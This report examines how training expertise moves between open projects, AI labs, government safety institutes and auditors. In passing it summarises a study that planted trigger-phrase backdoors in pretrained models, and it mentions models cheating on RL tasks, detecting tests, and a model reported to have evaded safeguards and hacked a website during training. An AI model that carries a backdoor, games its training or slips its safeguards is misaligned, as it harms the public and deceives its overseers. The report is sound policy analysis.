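Before these projects published their methods, a newcomer mostly learned this work from colleagues. Hugging Face's training guide contains much of what those colleagues would have said. It explains what order to test changes in and how much evidence to require before accepting one. Its checklist for the days before launch includes stress-testing the GPUs and making sure that the job can restart itself from a checkpoint. None of this is hard to understand, but a beginner could easily overlook it until the first crash.

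The most instructive part is probably the account of the restart after a trillion tokens. The loss curve looked fine, but SmolLM3 was scoring slightly worse than the team's previous, smaller model had at the same stage. The team eventually found a mistake in how the software set random starting values when it split the model across GPUs. Readers of the guide learn to look for this bug, and they also see why experience helped, since the team noticed the problem only because it had a previous model to compare with.

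Published checkpoints can give a new team something similar. On 30 November 2026, Ai2 released Olmicro, a set of five models with between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters, along with 1,707 checkpoints saved during training. A group that copies the recipe can compare its run with a healthy one every 1,000 steps. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* says the smallest model takes about a day to pretrain on one machine with eight Nvidia B300 GPUs, and the largest takes about a week on 16 of these machines. A student with access to one such machine could make a mistake training the smallest model, find it and try again within a week.

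Olmicro also lets people practise forecasting. A line fitted to the results of the four smaller models predicted the largest one's average test score to within 0.3 points. A student can leave out the largest model, predict its score and check the prediction without paying to train it.

Marin runs its experiments in public, including those that fail, which the labs rarely do. But its runs are much smaller than theirs, so its failures may not show which ideas work in small tests and then fail at frontier scale.

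Reading is still a limited substitute for doing the work, because a reader of the guide already knows that there is a bug and that the explanation will soon follow. The Hugging Face team had to decide whether a slightly low score meant anything, and then whether to throw away a trillion tokens of training.

### How far below the frontier these runs are

Using the same rule of thumb as before, the compute for pretraining Olmo 3 was

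6 × 32×10^9 × 5.5×10^12 ≈ 1.06×10^24 FLOP

Grok 4 used about 470 times as much. It used about 80 times as much compute as Apertus, the largest of the three university and nonprofit runs at about 6.3×10^24 FLOP. If frontier compute grows fivefold a year, these gaps equal 3.8 and 2.7 years of growth. The current gaps are probably larger, because Astra is likely to have used more compute than Grok 4.

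The gap is much smaller compared with a lab's minor releases. *Buy versus Build an LLM* gives 2.1 million GPU-hours for the larger gpt-oss model, which OpenAI released with open weights in 2025. That is about 1.5 times the figure for Olmo 3. Someone who helped train Olmo 3 has worked on a run about as big as some that lab employees work on.

Skills carry over when the problem they address stays the same as the number of chips grows. Dealing with hardware failures changes the most. The table assumes one failure per 50,700 chip-hours, as in Meta's Llama 3 run, and uses Infobae's unconfirmed duration for Astra.

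| Run | Chips | Chip-hours | Average time between failures | Expected failures in the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B on a university machine | 4 | 1,700 | 17 months | 0.03 |
| Olmicro 2.7B | 128 | 21,500 | 17 days | 0.4 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 1,024 | 1.4 million | 2 days | 27 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100,000 | 216–288 million | 30 minutes | 4,300–5,700 |

A student who trains Pythia-1B will probably never see a hardware failure. The Olmo team would see a few dozen, or about 170 at the higher failure rate that Meta reported for a job of the same size. That is enough to learn how to diagnose a failed GPU and restart a run. But when failures are two days apart, a team can stop the whole run to fix each one. The Olmo team therefore had no reason to build the software needed when failures come every half hour, which keeps most of the cluster training during repairs.

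Silent data corruption is too rare to learn about at this scale. If it occurred at the same rate as in Meta's Llama 3 run, Olmo 3 would have had less than a 50% chance of even one case, while Astra would have had 60 to 80 cases.

Other engineering skills carry over better. Olmo 3's software used about 41% of the chips' theoretical speed, similar to what other competent teams report for jobs on a hundred or so GPUs. An engineer who can achieve that knows how to split a model across chips and find the slow parts of the program. They would have to learn about new kinds of network delay at 100,000 chips, but they would know what to measure.

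Skill in judging small experiments seems to carry over best. Ai2's largest routine experiments trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, which takes about 6×10^20 FLOP. The final pretraining run used about 1,800 times as much compute. The factor for Meta's Llama 3 was 3,800, so the Olmo team had to make a similar leap. Both teams also found that small models do no better than guessing on many tests. The Olmo team therefore measured how much probability a model gave to the right answer, much as Meta had, because this improves steadily even while the test score is still at chance.

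Choosing data also teaches habits that people will need at a lab, such as distrusting a promising dataset until a small model has trained on it. The main reason to be cautious about applying lessons from small models is that some effects appear only in larger ones, and nobody outside the labs has a model large enough to check for them.

Some post-training experience carries over, since Tülu 3's results held up well on larger models. But Ai2 tried to improve about ten test scores, while the labs try to improve hundreds at once, and Interconnects says best practice for that is far from established. Open projects also employ too few people to easily practise coordinating hundreds.

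Mistakes also cost more in larger runs. The Olmo team ended its 32-billion-parameter pretraining run early, at 5.5 trillion of a planned 5.9 trillion tokens. A bad decision of that kind might waste a few hundred thousand dollars, but at Astra's scale it could waste tens of millions. People who have made only the cheaper decision may well be more cautious or slower when making the expensive one.

### Do the people stay?

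The best evidence comes from Ai2, which lost much of its most experienced training team within a few months in 2026. Its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, left in March. GeekWire's *Microsoft hires former Ai2 CEO Ali Farhadi and key researchers* reported that he was joining Microsoft's new Superintelligence team with Hanna Hajishirzi, who led the work on Olmo, and two other senior colleagues.

By about May, at least ten former Ai2 people were at Microsoft, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft adds more former Ai2 researchers to its Superintelligence team*. GeekWire newly named six researchers: Luca Soldaini, Kyle Lo, Dirk Groeneveld, Pete Walsh, Matt Jordan and Jake Poznanski. All six are core contributors to Olmo 3, so the project lost at least a fifth of its core group within about six months of publishing the paper. Groeneveld was also the first author of the original OLMo paper, so his experience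 went back to the project's beginning.

Money for compute seems to have been a big part of the reason. Ai2's board chair, Bill Hilf, told GeekWire that Farhadi wanted to do research at the frontier of large-scale AI, and that it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". Ai2's main funder is now a $3.1 billion foundation that prefers applied AI to expensive frontier research, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft hires top AI researchers from Allen Institute for AI*. The foundation is also replacing Ai2's annual budget with funding for individual proposals. People who specialise in training large models had good reason to look for jobs elsewhere, even without a pay rise.

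Ai2 has other money for models. The National Science Foundation and Nvidia are backing a five-year, $152 million project at Ai2 to build open models for science, and it brought a new computing cluster online around the time of the later departures. That is a lot of money for a nonprofit, but if Infobae's estimate for Astra is right, the full $152 million would pay for between 15% and 30% of one frontier run.

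The departures didn't end Ai2's open work. The ten people who left were about 5% of a staff of around 200, and most of Olmo 3's core contributors weren't on GeekWire's list. Noah Smith, who leads the $152 million project, stayed. When the institute released Olmicro in November, it announced three more releases for the same week, covering research agents, web navigation and a model that handles images. Olmicro's largest model is less than a tenth the size of Olmo 3. Ai2 made Olmicro small because researchers had asked for models they could study on modest hardware, though the loss of people or the funder's preferences may also have played a part.

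Microsoft's interest is also some evidence that experience from open projects is useful at a company with far more resources. It assigned the group to the team's core mission and to post-training, where outside experience should be most useful. But Microsoft was developing its own models to depend less on OpenAI, so it may have valued these researchers more than OpenAI or Anthropic would have.

We can't tell from a single institute how common such moves are, and there seems to be no systematic record of where people go after working on open training projects. Some stay in public-interest work. For example, three of the researchers behind Pythia later worked on the "Deep Ignorance" data-filtering study with the UK AI Security Institute. Three of the Ai2 group, including Farhadi and Hajishirzi, are keeping their posts at the University of Washington, so they can still teach students, though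 they probably can't teach them Microsoft's unpublished methods.

Even when nobody leaves for a lab, open projects find it hard to keep a team together. Doctoral students graduate, and grants end. Interconnects says the Tülu 3 team didn't go straight on to Tülu 4 because its members had other interests, whereas a company whose income depends on its models can keep the same people training one model after another. Starting up again also takes time. Interconnects estimates that a team that had worked on nothing else all year would have finished Tülu 3 about a month sooner.

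## How does the shortage affect government institutes?

Governments want their own staff who can judge frontier models, but they have to hire them on public-sector pay and keep them independent of the companies. Britain started building such a team in 2023 with one researcher, and for a while it published a running total of the team's experience.

### Counting years of experience

That researcher was Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD to join the science and technology department. He had three years of experience in frontier AI, and the department had about 1,500 civil servants. The government then set up the Frontier AI Taskforce to test advanced models. Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, tracked its growth by adding up the team's years of frontier experience. After 11 weeks, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) reported a total of more than 50 years. By the end of October,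 the research team's capacity had tripled, and Hogarth (2023), in *Frontier AI Taskforce*, put the total at 150 years. The Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and was renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025. Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, called the total "our core KPI" (key performance indicator) and reported 168 years for January 2024.

The first report doesn't define frontier experience. Some of the researchers had worked at Microsoft or DeepMind, but others came from two nonprofits, the Center for AI Safety and Redwood Research, or from a university centre at Berkeley, the Center for Human-Compatible AI. So someone could apparently add five years to the total without having worked on a large training run.

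The numbers suggest the same thing. Hogarth reported 23 technical researchers in early February, which works out at

168 ÷ 23 ≈ 7.3 years each

An average researcher with 7.3 years of experience would have started in 2016, a year before Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The total may have covered more people than those 23, which would lower the average. But even an average of five years would put the average start just before OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model half the size of SmolLM3. Most of those years must have gone into more general AI research.

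The total also grows without new hires. A team of 23 gains 23 years of experience every year, so perhaps four to six of the 18 years added between November and January came just from time passing. And a year at DeepMind in 2017 counts as much as a year spent on the newest models, even though the scale of training changes so fast.

Adding up staff members' years of experience was still a reasonable way to show ministers that a department with almost no AI researchers had built a team in a few months, but the total doesn't show how many of them had trained a large model. The AI Security Institute (AISI) seems to have dropped the figure soon afterwards. Its *Fourth progress report* (May 2024) counts more than 30 technical researchers and gives no total of years. The institute's 2026 description of itself also gives a headcount.

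### Who works at AISI now

By June 2026, the AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. In October, the government promised it another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

Several of AISI's senior people came from the labs, but their experience there differed, and at least one of the most senior had not come from a training team. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, had led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind that worked on alignment (getting models to behave as people intend). Jade Leung, the chief technology officer until September 2026, had led OpenAI's governance team, which is a policy job. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that she was giving up her full-time posts for personal reasons but would stay on as vice-chair.

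Most of the AI Security Institute's job offers are between £65,000 and £145,000. In *Misuse Red Team*, an advertisement with a September 2026 deadline, the top level combines a base salary of £74,605 with a "technical allowance" of £70,395. The institute also pays about £21,600 into a pension. Even so, £145,000 (about $195,000) is a little over a third of what top engineers at big technology companies earn on average. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reports that many of the staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, and that some call their time in government a "tour of duty".

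Government institutes are at a disadvantage in experience as well as pay. Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive* quotes the Taskforce's second progress report, which listed the chance to learn at a leading AI organisation among the things that kept researchers from joining. AISI can offer researchers early access to models and plenty of compute, but they won't take part in a frontier-scale run there.

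The AI Security Institute (AISI) doesn't require experience of frontier-scale training in its job advertisements either. In a 2023 advertisement, it asked for excellent knowledge of "training, fine-tuning, scaffolding, prompting, deploying, and/or evaluating" advanced models, so any one of these was apparently enough. In 2026, it asked for hands-on research with language models, giving training as one example alongside fine-tuning, evaluation and safety research, but didn't specify the scale of training. It also preferred candidates with published papers and counted experience of attacking or securing AI systems as a bonus. In October 2026, AISI listed eight openings, each in a different team, and none of the teams was named for training models. Job titles don't tell us much about requirements, but AISI appears to hire for the work it does, which is mostly testing, attacking and studying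 models that companies have already trained.

AISI may not be able to make full use of a training expert at the moment. According to the New York Times, its researchers don't receive information about how the top models are trained. AISI claims on its website that its work with companies gives it "privileged access to their development approaches". These could both be true, because a company can explain its safeguards in detail without revealing its data mix or RL tasks. But if the Times is right, a training expert who joined AISI would have few training records to study.

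AISI has no regulatory power, so it can't require companies to share the records or even the models. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described reports in September that neither company would let AISI test its new models. This was Anthropic's second refusal in a month.

### A pretraining study done with a lab

AISI can also draw on its partners' training experience. In 2025, it worked with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, on a study of data poisoning, in which an attacker plants text that a developer will later collect and train on. Souly, Rando and colleagues published the study as *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

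The team pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each one's training data. Each document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. If the attack worked, the model would behave normally until it saw the phrase and then produce gibberish. A hundred documents weren't reliably enough, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. Researchers had often assumed that an attacker needs to control a certain percentage of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison.

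This is a harmless fault in fairly small models, and the study doesn't show whether so few documents could teach a frontier model something worse.

Half of the models, including the largest, used about 20 tokens per parameter, so for them the rule of thumb for compute becomes

C ≈ 6 × N × 20N = 120 × N²

That gives 2.0×10^22 FLOP for the largest model, nearly the same as one of the data-filtering runs by AISI and EleutherAI. All 72 models together come to roughly 2.5×10^23 FLOP. At the speed of the EleutherAI runs, this would take about 170,000 chip-hours and cost around half a million dollars, less than 1% of AISI's annual budget. AISI could have afforded the chips itself, so the main benefit of working with a lab was probably the lab staff's experience with pretraining. The EleutherAI project shows that a nonprofit can also supply that experience when the models are this small.

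### The American and European offices

The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has had the more basic problem of keeping a director. In April 2026, its director was hired and fired within days, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Chris Fall took over and left after about three months. His departure left the centre without a permanent head, Stanciuc (2026) reported in July in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*. Arvind Raman, who already ran CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, became acting director, according to Bennet (2026) in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. The permanent post was still vacant in November.

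By then the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and had stopped publishing its research. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. Nobody seems to have published a count of its staff. The White House was taking closer control. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior officials would move there. Former officials later told the Associated Press that the centre's leaders had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Supporters think the change could bring the centre more influence and money, while critics worry that politics could affect its findings.

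Low funding and leadership turnover are probably bigger problems for CAISI than a shortage of training experience. Its whole budget would cover one year's pay for one of the best-paid researchers at OpenAI, and few people would leave a lab for an office that had lost two directors in four months.

The European Union's AI Office has the opposite problem, with strong legal powers but too few people to use them. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand technical documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and issue fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). A unit called A3 handles the most advanced models. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the unit's size at 36, and other reports differ by a person or so. A Swedish report, *EU blir världens AI-polis* (Dagens PS), puts the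 whole AI Office at around 145 people and says that supervising the most powerful models will probably take more than 150. It attributes much of the slow hiring to fixed EU salaries.

tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian article based on reporting by Politico, adds that A3 had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025. The Commission then appointed Matthieu Delescluse, a long-serving official with a doctorate in neuroscience, who had worked on telecoms policy and technology funding. He had no direct experience in AI safety. That may matter less than it sounds, since the head of a regulatory unit mostly needs to know how to run one. But somebody on the staff has to understand the technical answers.

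The first answers to the AI Office were due soon after its powers began. It sent its first formal requests for information in late August. *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (Mondaq) gives the date as 29 August, while *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) gives 24 August. Some of the requests went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data, and a lawyer could check most of those replies. Other requests covered security, outside evaluations and how companies monitor their models after release. Their recipients included developers of some of the most advanced models. If the replies aren't good enough, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself.

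The AI Office can also call on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* names the lead adviser as Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford. Such a panel can supply a lot of knowledge about testing and verification. But most people with current experience of frontier-scale training work for companies the AI Office regulates, so they wouldn't count as independent.

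### What an official could miss

There seems to be no published test of how well officials with and without experience of training models understand the same company document, so what follows is reasoning from how training works. The statements in the table are invented, except for the figures in the first row, which are DeepSeek-V3's.

| Statement in a company's account | How a newcomer might read it | What an experienced reader would ask |
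|---|---|---|
| The model has 671 billion parameters and we trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens | The compute is far above the EU's threshold | How many parameters does it use for each token? |
| The loss followed our forecast | The model can do about what the company expected | Which abilities did you forecast, and which surprised you? |
| We went back to an earlier checkpoint nine times | The run was out of control | What caused the trouble, and did you skip any data? |
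| We removed some RL tasks partway through | Routine tidying | Had the model learned to cheat on them, and did you undo that training? |
| We tested the model before release | The company tested the version it released | Which checkpoint did you test, and how did you train it afterwards? |

The first mistake has the clearest consequences, because the EU's threshold for systemic risk is 10^25 FLOP. Using all the parameters, the usual formula gives

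6 × 671×10^9 × 14.8×10^12 ≈ 6.0×10^25 FLOP

But V3 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so the correct figure is about 3.3×10^24, well under the threshold. An official could learn this in an afternoon from DeepSeek's papers, and the last question in the table takes only common sense. The middle rows are harder. Meta's OPT team constantly had to go back to earlier checkpoints, though doing so can sound alarming. A dull-sounding mention of removed RL tasks could be the document's only trace of a model that had spent days learning to cheat.

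The most serious gaps are probably things the company doesn't mention. An engineer who has run reinforcement learning knows that a company can compare the model's behaviour at different checkpoints and review task attempts that scored suspiciously high. Someone who doesn't know what records the company is likely to have can't ask for them, and the company has no particular reason to volunteer them. One or two experienced people could help a whole office by writing the list of questions.

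Officials can also learn a lot by ignoring the account and testing the finished model, which doesn't require knowing how it was trained. AISI's red team, which attacks models to find their weaknesses, took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in spring 2026, according to the New York Times. The institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. In another exercise, models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network much faster than the 20 hours a skilled human would usually need.

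A successful attack proves that the model can do something, but a failed one is weaker evidence that it can't. The testers may not have tried the right approach, or the model may have detected the test and behaved differently, a possibility AISI is also studying. The poisoning study illustrates how serious this problem can be. A tester who doesn't know the trigger phrase could ask a poisoned model thousands of questions and see nothing wrong. Inspecting the training data might reveal the poisoning.

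Testing a finished model also comes too late to prevent anything that happens during training. AFP reported that a rogue OpenAI model got around its safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website for health statistics. The incident came to light in September 2026. A month later, the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) noted that risks are now emerging earlier, while companies are still developing their models. The institute wants to help write good practice for this stage but isn't trying to impose requirements.

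AISI's advice to ministers increasingly concerns how companies build models. In November, it wrote to the prime minister that AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", because companies are using AI to build their next models. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the letter and reports the institute's view that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, though it was highly uncertain. An institute that gives this kind of advice will need staff who understand how labs build models, or at least access to people who do.

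### Officials with shares in the labs

Hiring those people from the labs creates conflicts of interest. From the start, the Taskforce applied its department's normal conflict-of-interest policy. It also applied the civil service's business appointment rules, which can restrict the jobs officials take after they leave.

Hogarth had been an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined. The New York Times reported that Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and might soon be worth $900 billion. Shares sold for $10,000 at the first valuation could have been worth up to $2.25 million at the second, although new investors usually dilute existing stakes, so the real figure would be lower. Hogarth called the decision "expensive" but right.

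A lab researcher with a lot of equity could face the same choice on top of a large pay cut. Anthropic has been a public company since November 2026, so its shares should now be easier to sell, but selling them doesn't remove every conflict. An official on a two-year appointment may want a job at one of the labs afterwards, and so has some reason to avoid antagonizing them. Strict rules on later jobs would reduce this problem but would probably deter some of the best candidates.

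### Where would auditors come from?

New laws may soon create a need for many more people who can do this work. In September 2026, Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and other groups asked the US Senate to make independent audits of advanced AI mandatory, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The letter doesn't cover who would carry out the audits. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. In November, Dario Amodei proposed that American law require risk assessments and outside evaluators inside AI companies, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*.

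How much training experience auditors need would depend on the rules. Checking that a company published its safety policy and followed the steps in it is ordinary audit work. Another of Amodei's proposals would be much harder to check. He wants Congress to bar developers for 60 to 90 days from using their latest models to train future ones. A model can help train another in many ways, such as filtering or writing the training data, scoring attempts in RL, or writing the training code. An auditor would have to know where to look for each, and couldn't tell from the finished model whether the company had obeyed.

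Auditing under such a law might still take only 5 to 30 people who had worked on large training runs, assuming the law covered five to fifteen companies and each audit team had one or two such people. The rest of each team could be specialists in security, testing or ordinary auditing. Even 30 would be a small share of the people with some frontier-scale experience, who number at least in the hundreds, but it would be a lot for the nonprofits and government offices that now do this work.

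A law that sets a date for audits without paying for training could leave government institutes with fewer experts than they have now, because private auditors and the labs would be hiring from the same small group. Nonprofits such as METR and Apollo Research are the obvious first source of auditors, since they already assess the labs, but their teams inside the companies have only about six people each. Consulting firms could hire faster, and Accenture has already started, though it also does other business with Anthropic. Private auditors may well try to hire staff away from AISI, since they have the testing skills.

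## What do former lab employees bring with them, and what may they not share?

Former lab employees who join a nonprofit or government office have seen how a company makes a frontier model, but they no longer have the code, records and colleagues they relied on there. Economists have studied how much knowledge workers in other industries take with them when they change employers, mostly by tracking patents.

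### What patents reveal about hiring

A patent cites earlier inventions that it builds on, so its citations give a rough record of who learned from whom. In *Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks*, Almeida and Kogut (1999) used these citations to check whether later inventors in the same region cited important semiconductor inventions more often than expected. Their comparison group was patents on similar technology from the same period, because chip companies cluster together anyway. Knowledge stayed local only in some regions, above all Silicon Valley. Almeida and Kogut also looked at the patent holders' careers and found that engineers moving between firms helped to explain the local spread.

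The geography is similar in AI. OpenAI and Anthropic are in San Francisco and METR is across the bay in Berkeley, so a researcher can leave a lab for a nonprofit without moving house.

*Recruiting for Ideas* (Singh and Agrawal, 2011) compared how often a company cited an inventor's earlier patents before and after hiring that inventor, with similar patents as a baseline. On average, hiring the inventor raised the company's use of those patents by about 219%. Almost half of the increase came from the new recruit building on her own earlier ideas, and the working-paper version reports that her role stayed surprisingly large over time.

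This is discouraging for an institute that hires people for a two-year "tour of duty", as some AISI staff describe their time there. If AI know-how is like these inventions, the institute loses much of it when the person leaves.

A third study is more encouraging for safety organisations. *Learning-by-Hiring* (Song, Almeida and Wu, 2003) examined the patents of engineers who moved from American firms to foreign ones. Knowledge was more likely to move with them when the new employer was less tied to its established ways of working, when the engineer's expertise was far from the firm's existing knowledge, and when the engineer worked outside the firm's core technology. A small nonprofit that has never trained a large model fits at least the second condition very well.

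All three studies count patents, which record finished inventions. Patent counts miss practical knowledge, such as knowing not to ignore an odd crash, and AI labs keep most of their training methods secret instead of patenting them. The companies in these studies also had laboratories or factories where recruits could use what they knew. A nonprofit with eight GPUs lacks comparable facilities, so the 219% figure is no guide to how much it would gain from a recruit.

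### From lab to start-up

Anthropic is the best-known case of a group taking frontier-scale experience out of a lab. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021. Dario Amodei had been OpenAI's vice president of research, Tom Brown was first author on the GPT-3 paper, and Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish had led OpenAI's 2020 study of scaling laws. Not all of the founders had trained models, since Jack Clark had run policy, but together they had done most of the kinds of work that training a large model requires. By the end of 2021, Anthropic had published research on a model with 52 billion parameters.

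The founders couldn't take OpenAI's code with them, but they knew that the approach worked and which of them could do each part of it. Their departure created another lab, but it gave outsiders little of this knowledge.

Thinking Machines Lab, which OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati founded in February 2025, has found it harder to keep its people. According to Verdict, she brought about 20 former OpenAI employees with her and raised $2 billion before the company had a product. *Hoppade av OpenAI för att starta rival*, a Swedish article in Realtid, cites Business Insider's report that 13 of the 42 people on the original team had left by May 2026, including three of the six co-founders. The American Bazaar, drawing on the same report, says seven went to Meta, five to OpenAI and one to xAI.

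All 13 went to just three companies, each of which already trained large models, and none went to a university, nonprofit or government. That concentration is striking, though losing 31% of a founding team in 15 months may not be unusual for a start-up.

In January 2026, OpenAI rehired three co-founders of Mira Murati's startup, Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati’s AI Startup* (2026). A fourth co-founder, Lilian Weng, announced in July that she was leaving, saying that the role was taking a toll on her health and that she wanted a more focused job. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) cites a report that she was rejoining OpenAI to work on AI systems that help improve their successors.

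Money was a major reason for the departures. Meta gave co-founder Andrew Tulloch a package worth a reported $1.5 billion over six years (The Next Web, 2026). Many of the early staff had also just reached the "one-year cliff", when start-up employees usually become entitled to their first shares, so they could leave with some equity. But researchers also told Axios that they care about access to computing power, influence over what gets built and freedom to choose their technical approach. It is easier for a new company to offer freedom and influence than to provide a very large computing cluster.

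Thinking Machines kept some of its know-how when people left. The company grew from about 40 people to more than 150 over the same period, so over 100 newcomers had a chance to learn from the 29 original members who stayed. Start-ups can therefore increase the number of people with some of this experience, even if the largest companies later hire many of them.

Verdict describes similar trouble at two other companies. H Company, founded in France by former Google DeepMind employees, lost three of its five co-founders, who cited "operational differences". Safe Superintelligence refused to sell itself to Meta, which then hired its co-founder Daniel Gross.

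### From lab to nonprofit or government

The best-known lab alumni in public-interest work mostly had roles other than running large training jobs. Miles Brundage spent more than six years at OpenAI, where he led a team that considered how the company and society should prepare for very capable AI. He left in October 2024 and later founded AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing AI companies. Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI, then started the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI progress. Beth Barnes did alignment research before founding METR. AISI's most senior recruits from the labs had led alignment or governance teams.

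Paul Christiano worked more directly on training. At OpenAI, he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and their choices are used to score its outputs. The method became a standard part of post-training. He then founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and later led safety work at the American institute that became CAISI. Jacob Hilton also did reinforcement learning research at OpenAI before moving to ARC. But ARC's research is largely theoretical, so its researchers have few chances to use experience with large computing clusters.

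These prominent people are not a representative sample, since an engineer who quietly moved from a pretraining team to a nonprofit would be much harder to find. Still, the labs pay the most to keep people who can train their models, so the people who leave for public-interest work probably come more often from other teams.

People also move into AI companies from outside. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter by three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, describes their careers. Mikita Balesni was a founding member of the nonprofit Apollo Research before joining OpenAI. Jasmine Wang was a policy intern at OpenAI in 2019, later led a team at AISI, and returned to OpenAI in 2025 to work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Tomek Korbak had written his PhD on reinforcement learning for language models and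 applied those methods at Anthropic.

All three worked on safety at OpenAI. Korbak helped find out why the written reasoning of models like Astra had become harder to monitor. That work probably taught him a lot about how OpenAI trains them, which is useful to an outside evaluator even if he has never kept a large cluster running. "Former OpenAI researcher" could describe any of these people, so a nonprofit that hires one needs to know which work they did.

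### What they carry, and how long it lasts

Former employees bring several kinds of knowledge, which go out of date at very different speeds. The times in the table are estimates, and the last column gives the usual position, not legal advice.

| What they carry | Example | How long it stays useful | What they can usually share |
|---|---|---|---|
| General judgement | Treating an unexplained crash as a warning | Many years | Nearly all of it |
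| Specific methods | The data mix, the architecture, the settings for RL | Months to a couple of years | What the lab has published |
| How the lab makes decisions | Who can delay a release, and what evidence persuades them | Until the next reorganisation | Their general impressions, but not internal documents |
| Personal contacts | Whom to ask about a puzzling result | Until the contacts change jobs | An introduction, though the contact has secrets to keep too |

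General judgement lasts longest because the problems it applies to change slowly. Teams still fit curves to small runs, as Kaplan and McCandlish did in 2020, and changing one thing at a time is still a good way to find a bug. Someone who has been through several successful runs can also tell a newer team that a disappointing curve probably comes from a mistake in the setup, without revealing anything about a former employer.

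Knowledge of methods goes out of date much faster. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. Someone who left a pretraining team that summer may know a great deal about loss spikes but almost nothing about RL at the scale labs now use. Because training runs keep growing, much of what a person knows about networks or failure rates also soon becomes too optimistic.

Former employees know how a lab makes decisions, which may be the hardest thing for outsiders to learn any other way. According to a letter from members of Congress, two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports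 that the lawmakers took this from The New York Times. Someone who has sat through such an exchange would think to ask an AI company who can stop a test and whether anyone ever has, while an outsider might assume that the company's written safety policy fully describes how such decisions are made.

Contacts matter because an expert can often answer in five minutes a question that would take a newcomer weeks. Collins's laser builders got some of their most useful help by telephone. But the experts AI researchers would call are usually bound by confidentiality agreements, and since October 2026 they have had more reason to be careful about answering.

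A former lab employee can do less alone than their CV suggests. Even the estimate that five to ten people could retrain GPT-4 assumed they would have OpenAI's code and clusters. Wall Street analysts also seem to depend on their surroundings. Groysberg, Lee and Nanda (2008) found that when star analysts changed employers, their performance fell immediately and stayed lower for at least five years. It fell most for those who moved to a weaker firm and for those who moved without colleagues, and an engineer who leaves a lab alone for a nonprofit does both. Training models is a different job from analysing shares, but it requires more equipment, so an engineer may well lose more by moving.

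A single former employee can still be very useful to a safety organisation. They can notice when a company's explanation is implausible, or advise a project not to spend its whole compute budget on one untested idea. But to train a large model, they would need several colleagues with other skills and funding for the chips.

### What the law allows

Lab employees normally sign confidentiality agreements that continue after they leave. In the United States, trade-secret law also protects information that is valuable because competitors don't know it, such as an unpublished model architecture, if the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The law doesn't stop people from using their general skill and experience at a new job, but courts often have to decide where general skill ends and a secret begins.

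Knowledge of what failed can also be a trade secret, since a competitor could save a lot of money by not repeating the experiment. A former employee may know that a nonprofit's planned safety experiment won't work, because their lab spent three months on it, but not be free to explain why. Perhaps they can say "I wouldn't start with that one", but a cautious person may say nothing.

Employers can get into legal trouble too. More than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI, according to Axios, and Apple is suing the company. Apple alleges that OpenAI used its internal codenames to get confidential information from job candidates. Whether or not this is true, it shows why a careful organisation tells candidates not to reveal their employer's secrets in an interview.

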